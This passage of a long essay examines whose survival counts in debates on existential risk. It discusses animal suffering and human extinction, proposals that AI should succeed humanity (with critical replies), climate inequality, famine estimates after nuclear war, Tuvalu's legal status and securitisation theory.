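Parfit said something very similar about humans, arguing that the last 1% of deaths matter because of what they end. So Mitchell and the defenders of the species-level focus agree that extinction is a separate kind of loss, but disagree about whose extinction has this importance. Anyone who accepts Parfit's reasoning for humans needs a reason not to apply it to whales. Possible reasons include the achievements Parfit hoped for in science and justice, but these justify giving the extinction of whales less weight more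 easily than they justify ignoring it.

Mitchell's remedy is harder to apply. Mitchell proposes a "cosmopolitics" that goes beyond existing norms of humanity, embraces gratitude and welcomes the possibility of new worlds, even in the face of finitude. This could be good advice for a species that will certainly die out some day, as ours will, but it offers little help to a health ministry deciding whether to monitor sewage for new viruses.

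### May's tragedy

Some philosophers go further and ask whether other animals would be better off without us. In the newspaper essay *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, May (2018) tentatively answers that our extinction would be a tragedy and might also be a good thing. He means tragedy in the theatrical sense, where a character such as Oedipus or Lear commits a serious wrong and still has our sympathy. Here the character is humanity, and the wrong is the harm it does to animals through climate change, the spread of people into wild habitats, and factory farming.

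He weighs the suffering we cause animals against reason, art and science, which would all disappear with us. He says it would not be worth sacrificing even one person to save the works of Shakespeare. If a terrorist planted a bomb in the Louvre, few of us would save the paintings before the visitors. He therefore thinks that no quantity of art could justify the suffering we cause animals, unless they count for almost nothing.

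The Louvre example is persuasive about paintings, but it leaves out most of what people would lose. Nearly everyone who has ever lived got more from friends, children and food than from Shakespeare. May partly repairs this in *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, his summary of a later book, where he adds human happiness and our ability to shape our own lives. He also says a typical American eats about 22 pigs, 1,560 chickens and 65 cows in a lifetime. The figure for cows is too high, though chickens are the larger part of the problem anyway. His own total of 32 million cows slaughtered a year is about one for every ten Americans, or six or seven per person in a lifetime.

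May's question is about having children, and he does not ask anyone to die. His reason is that living people have a great deal to lose, while people who never exist have no lives to sacrifice. He compares humanity to a couple who somehow know that their child will grow up to be a Hitler.

The comparison assumes that the harm is fixed in advance. In *Against Human Extinction* (2018), Current Affairs replied to the essay by asking why humans should not just stop destroying the world. In 2018 May saw no reason to expect the harmful practices to diminish soon. In his later summary he is more hopeful and proposes fewer factory farms, help for people who can afford only cheap meat, and education and work for women, which tend to slow population growth. He still raises the question of extinction mainly because he thinks it makes reform more urgent.

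### Eight billion people and thirty billion animals

May's argument depends on how bad a farmed animal's life is compared with how good a person's is. Suppose that the 8 billion people alive have lives that are good on the whole, each valued at +1, and that 30 billion farmed animals have bad lives, each valued at −*w*. If *w* is 1, an animal's life is as bad as a person's is good. The total in billions is 8 − 30*w*, which is negative when *w* exceeds about 0.27.

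The values are invented, but 30 billion is a realistic figure for the land animals on farms at any one time. It is lower than the figures usually cited in this debate, which count the animals slaughtered in a year. Browning and Veit (2025), in *Longtermism and Animals*, report that farmers raise and kill about 70 billion chickens and 90 billion fish a year. A chicken bred for meat lives about six weeks, so the number alive at any one time is far below 70 billion. Browning and Veit seem to mix the two kinds of figure when they say that almost 75% of land vertebrates live on farms. Of the 100 billion land vertebrates they estimate, 30 billion would be 30%. Farmed fish live longer than chickens, and if 90 billion of them were alive at once, including them at the same weight as land animals would lower the threshold to about 0.07.

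Nobody knows the right value of *w*. One proposal is to count neurons. O'Brien gives 86 billion for a human brain and 70 million for a mouse's, which would make a mouse worth 0.0008 of a person. A chicken has about three times as many neurons as a mouse. If every farmed land animal were given a chicken's weight, the total would stay close to +8 billion. Browning and Veit find neuron counts unconvincing and want research on comparing welfare across species. That seems right, since nothing obvious connects the number of neurons to how much a broken leg hurts. But then whether our presence is good or bad for the world depends on a number that differs by a factor of hundreds between plausible methods.

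If *w* is 0.5, the total is −7 billion. That doesn't show that human extinction would be an improvement, because the sum leaves out wild animals and people could give up factory farming. O'Brien's lowest estimate of the number of wild vertebrates is 10 trillion. Suppose human extinction would free enough land to raise that number by 1%, or 100 billion, and ending animal farming would raise it by half as much. Suppose also that each extra wild animal has a value of −0.1 if such lives are slightly bad, or +0.1 if they are slightly good.

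| Billions of units | Extra wild lives slightly bad | Extra wild lives slightly good |
|---|---|---|
| People stay, farming continues | −7 | −7 |
| People stay, animal farming ends | +3 | +13 |
| People die out | −10 | +10 |

Whether extinction scores higher than the present state of things depends entirely on the value given to wild animals' lives. Reform scores higher than extinction in both columns, which illustrates the reply from Current Affairs. But if each extra wild life counted for +0.2, extinction would score 20 and reform 18.

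Even then, the table would not justify causing extinction. It compares states of the world but leaves out how each comes about, and killing 8 billion people would wrong every one of them. Someone who thinks in terms of rights rather than totals may reject the comparison altogether, and may also think factory farming is wrong whatever the total.

### Suffering in the wild

O'Brien assumes that most wild animals have bad lives. Many species produce huge numbers of young, most of which soon starve or are eaten. A fish that dies painfully an hour after hatching has had very little good in its life to outweigh the pain of its death. Browning and Veit agree that suffering in the wild is widespread but doubt that it outweighs the good. Much depends on whether newly hatched fish feel anything and whether the few survivors enjoy their lives.

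O'Brien supposes that 10 trillion wild animals die every year after only one minute of net suffering each, which adds up to about 19 million years of suffering annually (his own figure is 18.2 million). He puts the suffering of the animals we exploit for food at 16 billion years annually, more than 800 times as much. On these figures, our disappearance would spare animals a great deal of suffering, at least at first.

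O'Brien nonetheless suggests that our survival might be good for wild animals, because only humans could ever do much about their suffering. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and he estimates that wild animals would experience at least 19 quadrillion years of suffering in that time. Another century of factory farming would add 1.6 trillion. If humanity survived and eventually prevented even 0.01 per cent of the suffering in nature, it would prevent more suffering than that century of farming had added.

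But humans might also spread wild animals to other planets, either on purpose or by accident, if microbes on a badly cleaned spacecraft evolved into something able to feel. One more living planet would mean another 19 quadrillion years. If we are as likely to seed another planet as we are to relieve the suffering of wild animals on Earth, the hoped-for benefit disappears. O'Brien therefore wants strict legal controls on space missions. He estimates that cutting the chance of seeding one other planet by 0.1 percentage points does as much good as stopping all the suffering of food animals for more than a thousand years.

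This kind of reasoning alarmed critics when Bostrom applied it to people. It lets a tiny change in the probability of something very remote outweigh a thousand years of certain misery. Including animals does not remove that difficulty.

Browning and Veit point out another uncomfortable implication of adding up happiness across species. If dogs can feel as much pleasure as humans and are easier to please, they say, we would have reason to favour dogs over humans in deciding who should exist in future, and perhaps to accept fewer humans. They also observe that anyone who wanted as many happy animals as possible would do better with large colonies of mice than with farms, however humane. People who object to the neglect of animals usually want us to stop hurting the animals that exist, which does not require filling the world with whichever animals are easiest to make happy.

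### Humans as guardians

Ord defends the focus on humanity by arguing that humans are the only moral agents we know of, so nobody else could protect the animals. He allows that most of the future's value might lie outside humanity, in the flourishing of animals or in something else, and he values humanity largely because it could bring this about.

This is a better argument than the one O'Brien attributes to Nick Beckstead, an early longtermist. Beckstead argued that helping people does more for the distant future than helping farmed animals, because people, unlike animals, go on to help others. O'Brien accepts that giving painkillers to today's chickens might have no lasting effect, but abolishing factory farms would make a lasting difference, because it would spare all the chickens that farmers would otherwise have bred.

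Moral agency can also make things worse. Humans are the only species that could protect all the others, but they also cage and farm animals, so being the only candidate is not enough reason to trust them with that role. Ord's argument gives us reason to want moral agents to survive only if we expect them, on balance, to use their agency well.

O'Brien also objects to a passage in *The Precipice* in which Ord imagines humanity carrying animal species to other planets before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If wild lives are mostly bad, saving species this way would be a disaster for the animals themselves. Ord has replied that he was illustrating how much humanity might be able to do, not recommending it. He is not persuaded that the living world as a whole is worse than nothing. He wants humanity to protect its potential first and then think very carefully about how to use it, and he agrees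 that making bad attitudes to animals permanent would be a danger worth guarding against.

### Survival first, or better values first?

Jacy Reese Anthis co-founded the Sentience Institute, which studies how people come to care about more kinds of beings. In *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* (2018), he tentatively puts the risk that future beings will suffer ahead of the risk that few will exist. He wants to widen the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests people take seriously, before humanity becomes powerful enough to spread beyond the Earth.

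He worries less about animals in factory farms than about whatever takes their place, since a more advanced civilisation would probably find cheaper ways to make meat. Powerful beings have always used weaker ones for work, experiments and amusement. A future civilisation might do the same to enormous numbers of artificial minds, which would have no faces or voices to arouse pity.

The usual reply is that we should secure our survival because it keeps our options open, and let wiser descendants settle the rest. Anthis answers that survival keeps the bad options open too. Preferring to keep them all open assumes that our descendants will mostly choose well, which the argument was supposed to establish.

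The expected value of the future is *p* × *v*, where *p* is the chance that humanity survives and *v* is the value of the future if it does. Suppose *p* is 80%. If *v* is 100, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 1 unit. If *v* is 2, it adds 0.02, while a campaign that raised *v* by 0.1 would add 0.08, four times as much. If *v* is negative, a better chance of survival lowers the expected value. Anthis thinks *v* is close to zero, while most people who work on extinction think it is large.

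He admits that his estimate rests mainly on intuition. He also grants that technical research on AI is probably easier than changing what society cares about, which he considers the best argument against his position. One point in his favour is that humans will always have selfish reasons to work on their own survival, while pigs and computer programs cannot lobby for themselves. Anthis and Paez (2021) later made an academic case for the same strategy in *Moral circle expansion*.

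Widening the moral circle and preventing human extinction depend on each other. If humans die out, animal farming ends too, so a wider moral circle can no longer help farmed animals. Human survival, in turn, achieves little if the survivors are cruel. Which effort should be funded first depends on *v*, which no experiment will measure.

### Forests, reefs and the last person

The views discussed so far count only beings that can feel. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) rejects the view that only humans are valuable for their own sake and surveys other things that might be, both natural and artificial. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary (2021) of earlier work by Andrea Owe and Seth Baum gives the flourishing of ecosystems as one example. The summary also distinguishes denying that nonhumans have such value from failing to recognise it. Most of the literature on existential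 risk fails to recognise this value rather than denying it.

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley offered a test of whether people believe that ecosystems matter for their own sake. The last human alive sets about destroying every animal and plant within reach. No other person will suffer for it, yet most people who hear the story think the last person does wrong. If the story is changed so that only a forest is left to burn and nothing in it can feel, those who still object seem to value the forest itself.

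A person with this view could regret human extinction and still see some good in it. Wolves, elk and wild horses live in the abandoned land around Chernobyl despite the radiation. But the cause of our extinction would matter a great deal, because a nuclear winter would destroy forests that universal infertility would leave standing.

Valuing ecosystems can also conflict with caring about each animal. Conservationists dropped poison from helicopters over South Georgia to wipe out the rats that were eating seabird chicks. Somebody who values the island's ecosystem will probably approve, but the rats' suffering also matters to somebody who cares about each animal. O'Brien's plan to edit the genes of wild animals so that they suffer less would horrify many ecologists because it puts individual animals ahead of the ecosystem. Owe and colleagues note that views about nonhuman value can decide large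 questions about deforestation, expansion into space and the goals that people give to advanced AI. People who agree that humans are not the only thing of value could still disagree on all of these questions.

### Machines as heirs

If something other than humans can have value, perhaps something other than humans could inherit the future. Some people in AI hope for this. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, argued in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession by AI, or by humans merged with it, is inevitable. His reasoning went roughly like this:

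1. Nobody governs humanity as a whole or can settle for everyone how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so machines will become much more intelligent than people.
4. Over time the most intelligent beings acquire resources and power.

He encouraged people to see this as a great transition in the history of the universe. He said we can choose to regard the machines as our offspring and take pride in them, or to regard them as strangers and be horrified.

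The first step is weaker than it looks, because governments have held back from some technologies without a common ruler to make them. Many countries ban the cloning of human beings, and nobody is known to have done it. The fourth step is doubtful within a species, since the most intelligent people rarely hold the most power, but it describes relations between species fairly well. The survival of chimpanzees, for example, now depends on human goodwill. Even if all four steps hold, they show only that succession will happen, which does not justify bringing it about, just as the inevitability of death does not justify murder.

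Daniel Faggella, who writes about AI and organised a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025, sets a higher standard. He wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He requires it to be conscious, which rules out a world run by machines that feel nothing. But there is no accepted test for machine consciousness, and a system trained on human writing will describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any. If people hand over the world to machines they wrongly believe are conscious, nobody will be left to discover the mistake.

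If the machines are conscious and happy, that is a reason to be glad they exist, but replacing humans with them requires a further argument. One such argument is that humans use a lot of resources. If the resources that support one person could run a thousand equally happy digital minds, keeping 8 billion people would mean going without 8 trillion such minds. Anyone who judges outcomes by adding up welfare would have to recommend the exchange. The same reasoning led from dogs to mice, and seeing it applied to humans may make some readers reconsider whether adding up welfare was ever the right way to treat animals.

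Elon Musk has said that Larry Page, a founder of Google, once called him a speciesist for preferring humans to digital life. Writers on animal ethics use the word for people who sacrifice an animal's vital interests to trivial human ones, but the human interest in not being replaced is hardly trivial. A person can believe that a pig's pain matters as much as their own without being obliged to give up their home for the pig. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought the only question left for a human being would then be which side they were on.

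### Torres and the human future

Torres has been the most persistent critic of these hopes. In *Human Extinction* (2023) and many articles since, Torres distinguishes two events that people often confuse. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* disappears, whether or not anything replaces it. In final extinction, it disappears and leaves no successors. Torres argues that many people who say they want to prevent human extinction care only about the final kind, and that some, whom Torres calls "pro-extinctionists", would welcome the terminal kind.

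This is a serious charge about honesty. When a company says it wants to protect humanity from extinction, most listeners assume it means people like them and their grandchildren. If the company uses "humanity" to include any intelligent descendant, it could keep its promise even if all those grandchildren died.

The label is too broad if it covers everyone who can imagine a good future without *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom allows that our descendants might gradually become something else, which is very different from wanting machines to displace us. If people freely chose over many generations to change themselves or to have fewer children, the species might end without anyone being wronged. Sutton's argument, however, doesn't depend on people's consent. Torres's objection is strongest against this argument, and it doesn't require believing that the human genome is sacred.

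In *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre made a practical case for keeping humans in charge. He thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, broad competence and independence in one system. He wants governments to prevent this by limiting computing power and making developers liable for harm, while still letting developers build powerful tools. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on risks from technology. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports building it.

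The second condition matters for the debate over successors because it gives people who don't want such successors a way to refuse them. There may be many such people. *Extinction of the human species* reports Cremer and Kemp's criticism that Bostrom's idea of a desirable future owes a lot to transhumanism and that most people in the world today probably wouldn't share it.

Browning and Veit suggest that people who learn to take animals seriously may find it easier to do the same for sentient machines, and that a society that permanently fixes its present attitudes could exclude both from moral concern. They also want the designers of powerful AI to give it some concern for animals. Humans have a selfish reason to agree, because a machine that learns from human conduct how the strong should treat the weak will learn from our treatment of tens of billions of farmed animals.

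If machines are humanity's heirs because they learned from what humans wrote, they are also the heirs of some peoples much more than others. English makes up a large part of AI companies' training data, while most of the world's languages have hardly any text online. Even if a machine civilisation might last for a billion years and preserve Shakespeare's works perfectly, the Potawatomi, who have already been through one replacement, could reasonably ask what it had inherited from them.

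## Who survives when a catastrophe is not total

Most of the disasters that worry people who work on existential risk would leave somebody alive. People could then say that humanity had survived, whoever the survivors were. Critics think this statement hides the people who died. Defenders think it describes one important fact, and that other words can describe the rest.

The fullest debate about who would survive a catastrophe concerns climate change, because nearly all scholars in that debate expect it to kill some groups at higher rates than others and few expect it to kill everyone.

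### Thinking as a species

The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty comes from postcolonial studies, whose scholars distrust talk of humanity in general because it so often hides particular interests. In "The Climate of History", Chakrabarty (2009) argued that historians would nonetheless have to think of humans as a species to understand global warming.

Chakrabarty begins his argument with farming, which people took up about ten thousand years ago, after the last ice age, when temperatures settled into a range in which grasses such as wheat and barley grew well. No society chose that range, but every later society, capitalist or socialist, has depended on it. For most of history there were too few people to disturb it. Humans have since become a geological force by burning coal, oil and gas, so some scientists proposed calling the present epoch the Anthropocene. Geologists voted in 2024 not to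 make the name official. A history of capitalism can explain how people got into this position, but Chakrabarty thinks it cannot explain why the position is so dangerous, because the danger comes from disturbing conditions that human life depends on and may outlast capitalism.

He qualified the idea. People do not experience being a species in the way workers experience being exploited, and can only infer that they belong to one. He therefore wrote of a "negative universal history", in which a shared catastrophe brings people together without giving them a shared identity. Someone in Dhaka and someone in Houston, for example, can face the same danger and have little else in common. He also accepted that rich countries had produced most of the emissions and that warming would worsen inequality.

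Critics of Dipesh Chakrabarty's "The Climate of History" objected mostly to one sentence, in which he contrasted climate change with capitalism's own crises and wrote that this time there were "no lifeboats" for rich and privileged people. As evidence he cited a drought in Australia and fires in wealthy parts of California.

### Blame and lifeboats

Malm and Hornborg (2014), in *The geology of mankind?*, objected that humankind in general neither created the fossil-fuel economy nor keeps it going. They thought talk of the species was bad analysis and discouraged action. Malm made the case to a wider audience in Jacobin's *The Anthropocene Myth* (2015). People have used fire for perhaps a million years and have burned coal on an industrial scale for about two hundred. Something that all humans have always been able to do can't explain a change that a few of them made recently. The people who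 installed steam engines were a small class of British factory owners. When the British reached the coal seams of northern India, local people already knew how to dig and burn coal but had little interest in it, so the British forced farmers into the mines.

This argument is convincing about blame, but it applies more to some of the scientists who popularised the Anthropocene than to Chakrabarty, who had written that nothing inherent in the species pushed it towards fossil fuels. Malm also concedes that the Soviet bloc was at least as dirty as its rivals. He concentrates on capitalism because it is the system that still exists, which is a sensible reason for a campaigner. But Chakrabarty's point was that carbon dioxide has the same effect on a wheat field whichever system emits it.

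Who will live through the warming is a different question from who caused it. Malm and Hornborg answered that the rich would have lifeboats for as long as there were human societies. They contrasted rising seas in Bangladesh with those in the Netherlands, and Hurricane Katrina's effects on black neighbourhoods of New Orleans with its effects on white ones. Jessica Barnes, another critic, observed that a fire does less harm to a household with insurance and a car to escape in.

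The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 provided some evidence for both sides. One fire destroyed thousands of buildings in and around Pacific Palisades, among the richest neighbourhoods in the United States, and killed 12 people. Another burned Altadena, which had a long-established Black middle class, and killed 19, nearly all of them in the western half of the town, where evacuation orders came hours late. Wealth did not keep Pacific Palisades from burning, but it probably improved people's chances of getting out and of having somewhere else to live.

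Chakrabarty (2016), in *Whose Anthropocene?*, replied to these critics by name. He agreed that the poor suffer more "for now and in the immediate future", but found it ironic that scholars on the left shared rich people's confidence that they could buy their way out of anything. He argued that runaway warming would harm the grandchildren of the rich too, and that a collapse in population would deprive global capitalism of the cheap labour it depends on. He added that if only the poor were in danger, rich countries would have no reason to act, since they had never been known for altruism.

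That last argument shows why it would be useful for the rich to feel threatened, but not that they are threatened. Much of the disagreement is about how bad the warming will be. At two or three degrees, the rich can buy air conditioning, sea walls and houses on higher ground. Their money would protect them much less if harvests failed on several continents at once.

Chakrabarty then asked readers to suppose that his critics were right about the lifeboats, and that only rich humans survived a mass extinction. He argued, rightly, that the species would still have survived. This is a good defence of the word "species", but it also concedes the critics' complaint, since the survivors would be much the same sort of people as the well-connected passengers on Højme's spacecraft.

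In *Planetary Humanities*, Chakrabarty discusses an objection from Danowski and Viveiros de Castro. They reject the biological idea of species that he had borrowed from the naturalist E. O. Wilson, and they refuse to name the new epoch after any single culprit.

Pitcher (2022), in *The Popular Culture of Extinction and the Racialisation of Survival*, finds a similar difficulty in the protest group Extinction Rebellion. Its founding declaration says this is humanity's darkest hour, then lists "this nation" first among the things "we" hold dear. An open letter from Wretched of the Earth, a collective of Indigenous, black and brown groups, objected that many people were already living through what Extinction Rebellion expected in future. Pitcher also suggests that Western audiences take comfort from the thought that extinction would stay socially unequal to the end, with other people dying first.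 There is very little reason for that comfort in the best-known study of famine after a nuclear war.

### Famine after a nuclear war

Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. There it could block sunlight for years, lowering temperatures and causing crops to fail. In *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022), Lili Xia and colleagues combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve after six possible nuclear wars. Five were between India and Pakistan, and the sixth and largest was between Russia and the United States with its allies.

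The researchers assumed that international trade in food stopped and that people ate half of the grain normally fed to livestock. They calculated how many people each country could keep alive on 1,911 calories a day, and counted everyone else as without food. The table gives soot in millions of tonnes and people in millions.

| Warheads | Size of each (kilotons) | Soot | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
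|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 | 255 |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 | 926 |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 | 5,341 |

Humanity survives all six wars in the study, but in each one hunger kills far more people than the bombs do, and most of those who starve live in countries that took no part in the war. The largest war would use about a third of the 12,512 warheads that existed in 2023. Three or four years after it, the world's farms would produce about 90% fewer calories. Of the 6.7 billion people in the study, which used the 2010 population, roughly a billion would be left, about as many as were alive in 1800.

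Where the survivors live depends largely on latitude. The cold is worst in the middle and high latitudes of the northern hemisphere, and after the largest war most people in the United States, Russia, China and much of Europe would starve. Australia is the main exception. Without trade, wheat supplies about half of its calories, and in the model its spring wheat does well or loses little in the cooler weather. New Zealand also avoids the worst effects. Xia's team warned that both countries would probably face large numbers of refugees, and that national averages don't show differences within countries.

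A farm labourer in Queensland might have a better chance than a banker in London. In smaller wars, wealth matters more. A country that feeds a lot of grain to animals, as America does, can give that grain to people instead, while a poor country whose people already eat most of what they grow has no such reserve.

Who survives also depends on whether countries keep trading food. If trade continued after a small nuclear war, rich importers could outbid poor ones, but if it stopped, they would go hungry too. Assuming that trade stops completely is pessimistic but not absurd, because frightened governments tend to keep food at home. When food prices rose in 2007 and 2008, India, Vietnam and other countries restricted rice exports, and the world price of rice roughly tripled.

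Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, judged in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter* (2023) that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could probably feed their populations even after the largest nuclear war. Two of the five are poor, so survival would not be limited to rich countries. But peoples would survive very unevenly. English would still have tens of millions of speakers in Australia and New Zealand, while Estonian might have hardly any.

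All of these numbers depend on how much soot the fires produce and how widely it spreads. *Extinction of the human species* reports that a rival team led by Jon Reisner expects less soot and less spread, which would make the famine much smaller. Nobody can settle the matter by experiment, and the possible outcomes range from a terrible regional war to the deaths of most people alive.

### A warming that leaves humanity alive

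In October 2025, shortly before the United Nations climate conference in Brazil, Bill Gates published a memo criticising what he called the doomsday view of climate change. He wrote that climate change would have serious consequences, especially in the poorest countries, but that "it will not lead to humanity's demise". He said people would be able to live and thrive in most places on Earth for the foreseeable future.

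Most of the memo is about the implications for poor people. Gates argued that their biggest problems are still poverty and disease, and that a fixation on near-term emissions targets diverts money from what helps them most. He wanted governments to measure progress by people's quality of life as well as by temperature. He cited research from the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab that found expected deaths from climate change fall by more than half after accounting for projected economic growth, because richer people can protect themselves better. He also mentioned a low-income country whose government banned synthetic fertiliser partly to cut emissions, after which harvests collapsed and food prices soared. He still wanted emissions to reach zero, mainly by making clean technologies as cheap as dirty ones, and he asked donors to protect funding for vaccines and for crops that can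 withstand heat and drought.

The climate scientist Michael Mann thought Gates had it backwards, because no threat to developing countries is greater than climate change. The economist Jeffrey Sachs saw no reason to choose between reducing poverty and cutting emissions, since the world can afford both. President Trump hailed the memo as an admission that climate change was a hoax, and Gates called that a gigantic misreading. The episode shows how easily people take the claim that climate change will not end humanity to mean that it does not matter much.

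In *Existential risk for whom?*, Kolinjivadi (2026) gives the most hostile reading of Gates's statement. He calls it a telling confession of who counts as "humanity" and places it within a "right wing climate realism" that condemns billions of people to deadly risk while keeping adaptation for a privileged few.

This is an unfair account of the memo. Gates was asking for more money for adaptation in poor countries, and he argued that their present needs should come first because humanity will survive. Kolinjivadi's most striking number is also wrong. Citing Oxfam, he writes that the investments of the richest 0.1% produce more emissions in a day than half of humanity does in a year. But Oxfam was comparing individuals. It estimated that one person in the richest 0.1% emits over 800 kg of carbon dioxide a day, while one person in the poorest half emits about 2 kg a day, or 730 kg a year. As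 whole groups, the richest 0.1% emit about 6.6 million tonnes a day, and the poorest half emit 3 billion tonnes a year.

Kolinjivadi has a stronger point in asking what purpose the sentence about humanity's demise serves. If the question is how best to spend money on the poor, it hardly matters whether anyone will be alive in 2200. Gates's reassurance also covers only "most places", which leaves out the places most at risk.

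### States that could disappear

Tuvalu, a country of nine low islands in the Pacific, has about 11,000 people, roughly 0.00013% of the world's population. Its leaders, like those of Kiribati and the Marshall Islands, describe the same warming that Gates had in mind as a threat to their country's existence.

Paul Kench and colleagues (2018) compared aerial photographs and satellite images of Tuvalu and found that its land area grew by 2.9% between 1971 and 2014, even as the sea rose, because waves pile up sand and broken coral on many of the islands. But an island can keep its area and still become uninhabitable if it floods every year and salt gets into the drinking water. Tuvaluans seem to take that prospect seriously. More than four-fifths of the population entered the first ballot, in 2025, under a treaty that lets up to 280 of them move to Australia each year. At that rate, the whole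 country could leave in under forty years.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the highest court of the United Nations, gave a unanimous advisory opinion on what states owe one another over climate change. Law students from the Pacific had started the campaign for it, and Vanuatu led the effort to persuade the General Assembly to ask. The judges held that:

- States have a duty under international law to prevent significant harm to the climate.
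- A state that fails to act against emissions, for example by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels, may be committing a wrongful act.
- A state that breaks its duties may owe compensation to those it injures, if they can show that the breach caused the damage.
- A state that has declared its maritime boundaries need not redraw them as the sea takes its coast.
- A state that loses one of its constituent elements, such as its territory, does not necessarily cease to be a state.

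The opinion is not binding, though national courts can draw on it. Under its last point, Tuvalu could keep its seat at the United Nations and its fishing rights while its citizens lived in Brisbane. Every Tuvaluan might survive, and the state might survive in law, after the community on the islands had ended. Whether Tuvaluans would also survive as a people depends on how much of their shared life they could take with them.

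The Court also used the word "existential" in a much broader sense, calling climate change a problem "of planetary proportions that imperils all forms of life". The scientific evidence supports the islanders' narrower claim much better than this one. Gates and the islanders may not disagree on the facts, because he was talking about whether the species would continue and they were talking about whether their countries would.

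### How likely it is that nobody survives

Defenders of the species-level focus can say that they already have a term for disasters like these, which they would call global catastrophes.

What the term covers depends on the threshold. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, uses a tenth of the world's population. All six of Xia's wars meet the first threshold. The smallest, with about 280 million deaths, does not meet the second, because that is only 4% of the population in the study. The loss of Tuvalu falls far below both, so the reply works for nuclear famine but not for island states.

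Total extinction looks very hard to bring about, which strengthens the case for a broader term. *Extinction of the human species*, by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, reviews the main possible causes. To cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment that people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children.

He reports an estimate that the chance of human extinction from natural causes is less than one in 870,000 a year, or one in 8,700 a century, based on how long humans and their relatives have lasted. This may understate today's risk, since early humans did not depend on power grids and supermarkets. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and he knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could. Specialists disagree sharply about engineered diseases. One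 assessment rates the chance that they cause extinction as extremely low, while Ord puts the chance that they cause an existential catastrophe this century at 3%. Opinion is even more divided on AI. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something equally bad.

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill conclude that climate change is very unlikely to kill everyone directly, which supports Gates. Extreme scenarios are more uncertain. In one model, certain clouds that cool the planet could break up if carbon dioxide reached about 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's level, and this could add another eight degrees of warming. Luke Kemp and colleagues called such worst cases "dangerously unexplored".

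The defenders' second reply is that threats could combine. If a collapse makes extinction more likely, someone who cares only about the species should still try hard to prevent collapse. Ó hÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world recovering from nuclear war that could not organise a mission to deflect an asteroid. Several of the mass extinctions in the fossil record seem to have needed more than one cause. The asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs hit a world already under stress from huge volcanic eruptions. Ó hÉigeartaigh nevertheless thinks total extinction would be very hard to bring about, even with several threats at once.

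### Whether the survivors would recover

A simple sum shows how much depends on recovery. The chance of an existential catastrophe is roughly

*e* + *c* × *r*,

where *e* is the chance that a disaster kills everyone outright, *c* is the chance of a collapse that leaves survivors, and *r* is the chance that those survivors die out or never recover. Suppose that over a century *e* is 0.1% and *c* is 5%. If *r* is 1%, collapse adds only 0.05 percentage points, half as much as outright extinction. If *r* is 20%, it adds a full point, ten times as much. In the second case, people who work on extinction and people who work on famine should want many of the same things.

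The numbers are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of *r*. Ó hÉigeartaigh points out that there are no similar extinctions to learn from, because humans are so unlike other species. Many states and cities have collapsed, but their people always had neighbours, and usually someone nearby kept up the farming and the crafts. The Black Death left Europe's fields, tools and buildings intact. We can learn little from these cases about a world in which every large economy fails together.

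Several kinds of evidence would help:

- **Numbers.** Hanson's figure of 100 people for a refuge rests on how small some founding groups seem to have been. Those groups arrived in places with plenty to eat, and genetics and better archaeology could show how often others of the same size died out.
- **Food.** Researchers could test how much a district can grow with no imported fuel, fertiliser or seed. Sri Lanka ran part of this trial by accident when it banned synthetic fertiliser in 2021, and its rice harvest fell by at least a fifth.
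- **Industry.** MacAskill worries that survivors would find the easy coal already gone. Engineers could investigate whether a society can make steel and cement on a large scale with charcoal, water power and scrap.

What recovery requires would matter to the argument about whose survival counts. If one large, well-supplied country is enough to rebuild from, Australia might be sufficient, and its survival would meet the test of species survival even if almost every other people were lost. If recovery needs many scattered communities that know how to feed themselves without imports, then what Beckstead suggested about isolated peoples would also apply to farmers in Vanuatu, and everyone else would have a stake in their land and skills.

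## Who defines humanity and acts in its name

Anyone who rations grain after a nuclear war, bans a line of research or decides which coasts to defend has to choose between people. They may say they act for humanity, but no government represents all of humanity, and there has never been a vote that included everyone. Most of the people who write about humanity's survival work in two countries.

### How a problem becomes a security matter

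In the 1990s the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, worked out a theory of how governments come to treat a problem as a matter of security. They called the process securitisation, and it goes roughly like this:

1. A speaker, usually someone in authority, names a thing that must survive. The theory calls this the referent object, and it has traditionally been the state.
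2. The speaker says that something threatens its existence.
3. The speaker asks for exceptional measures that the normal rules would forbid, such as secret budgets or detention without trial.
4. If enough of the audience accepts this, the problem leaves ordinary politics and the measures go ahead.

Securitisation theory applies whether or not the threat is real. Politicians can securitise an imaginary conspiracy in the same way as an invading army.

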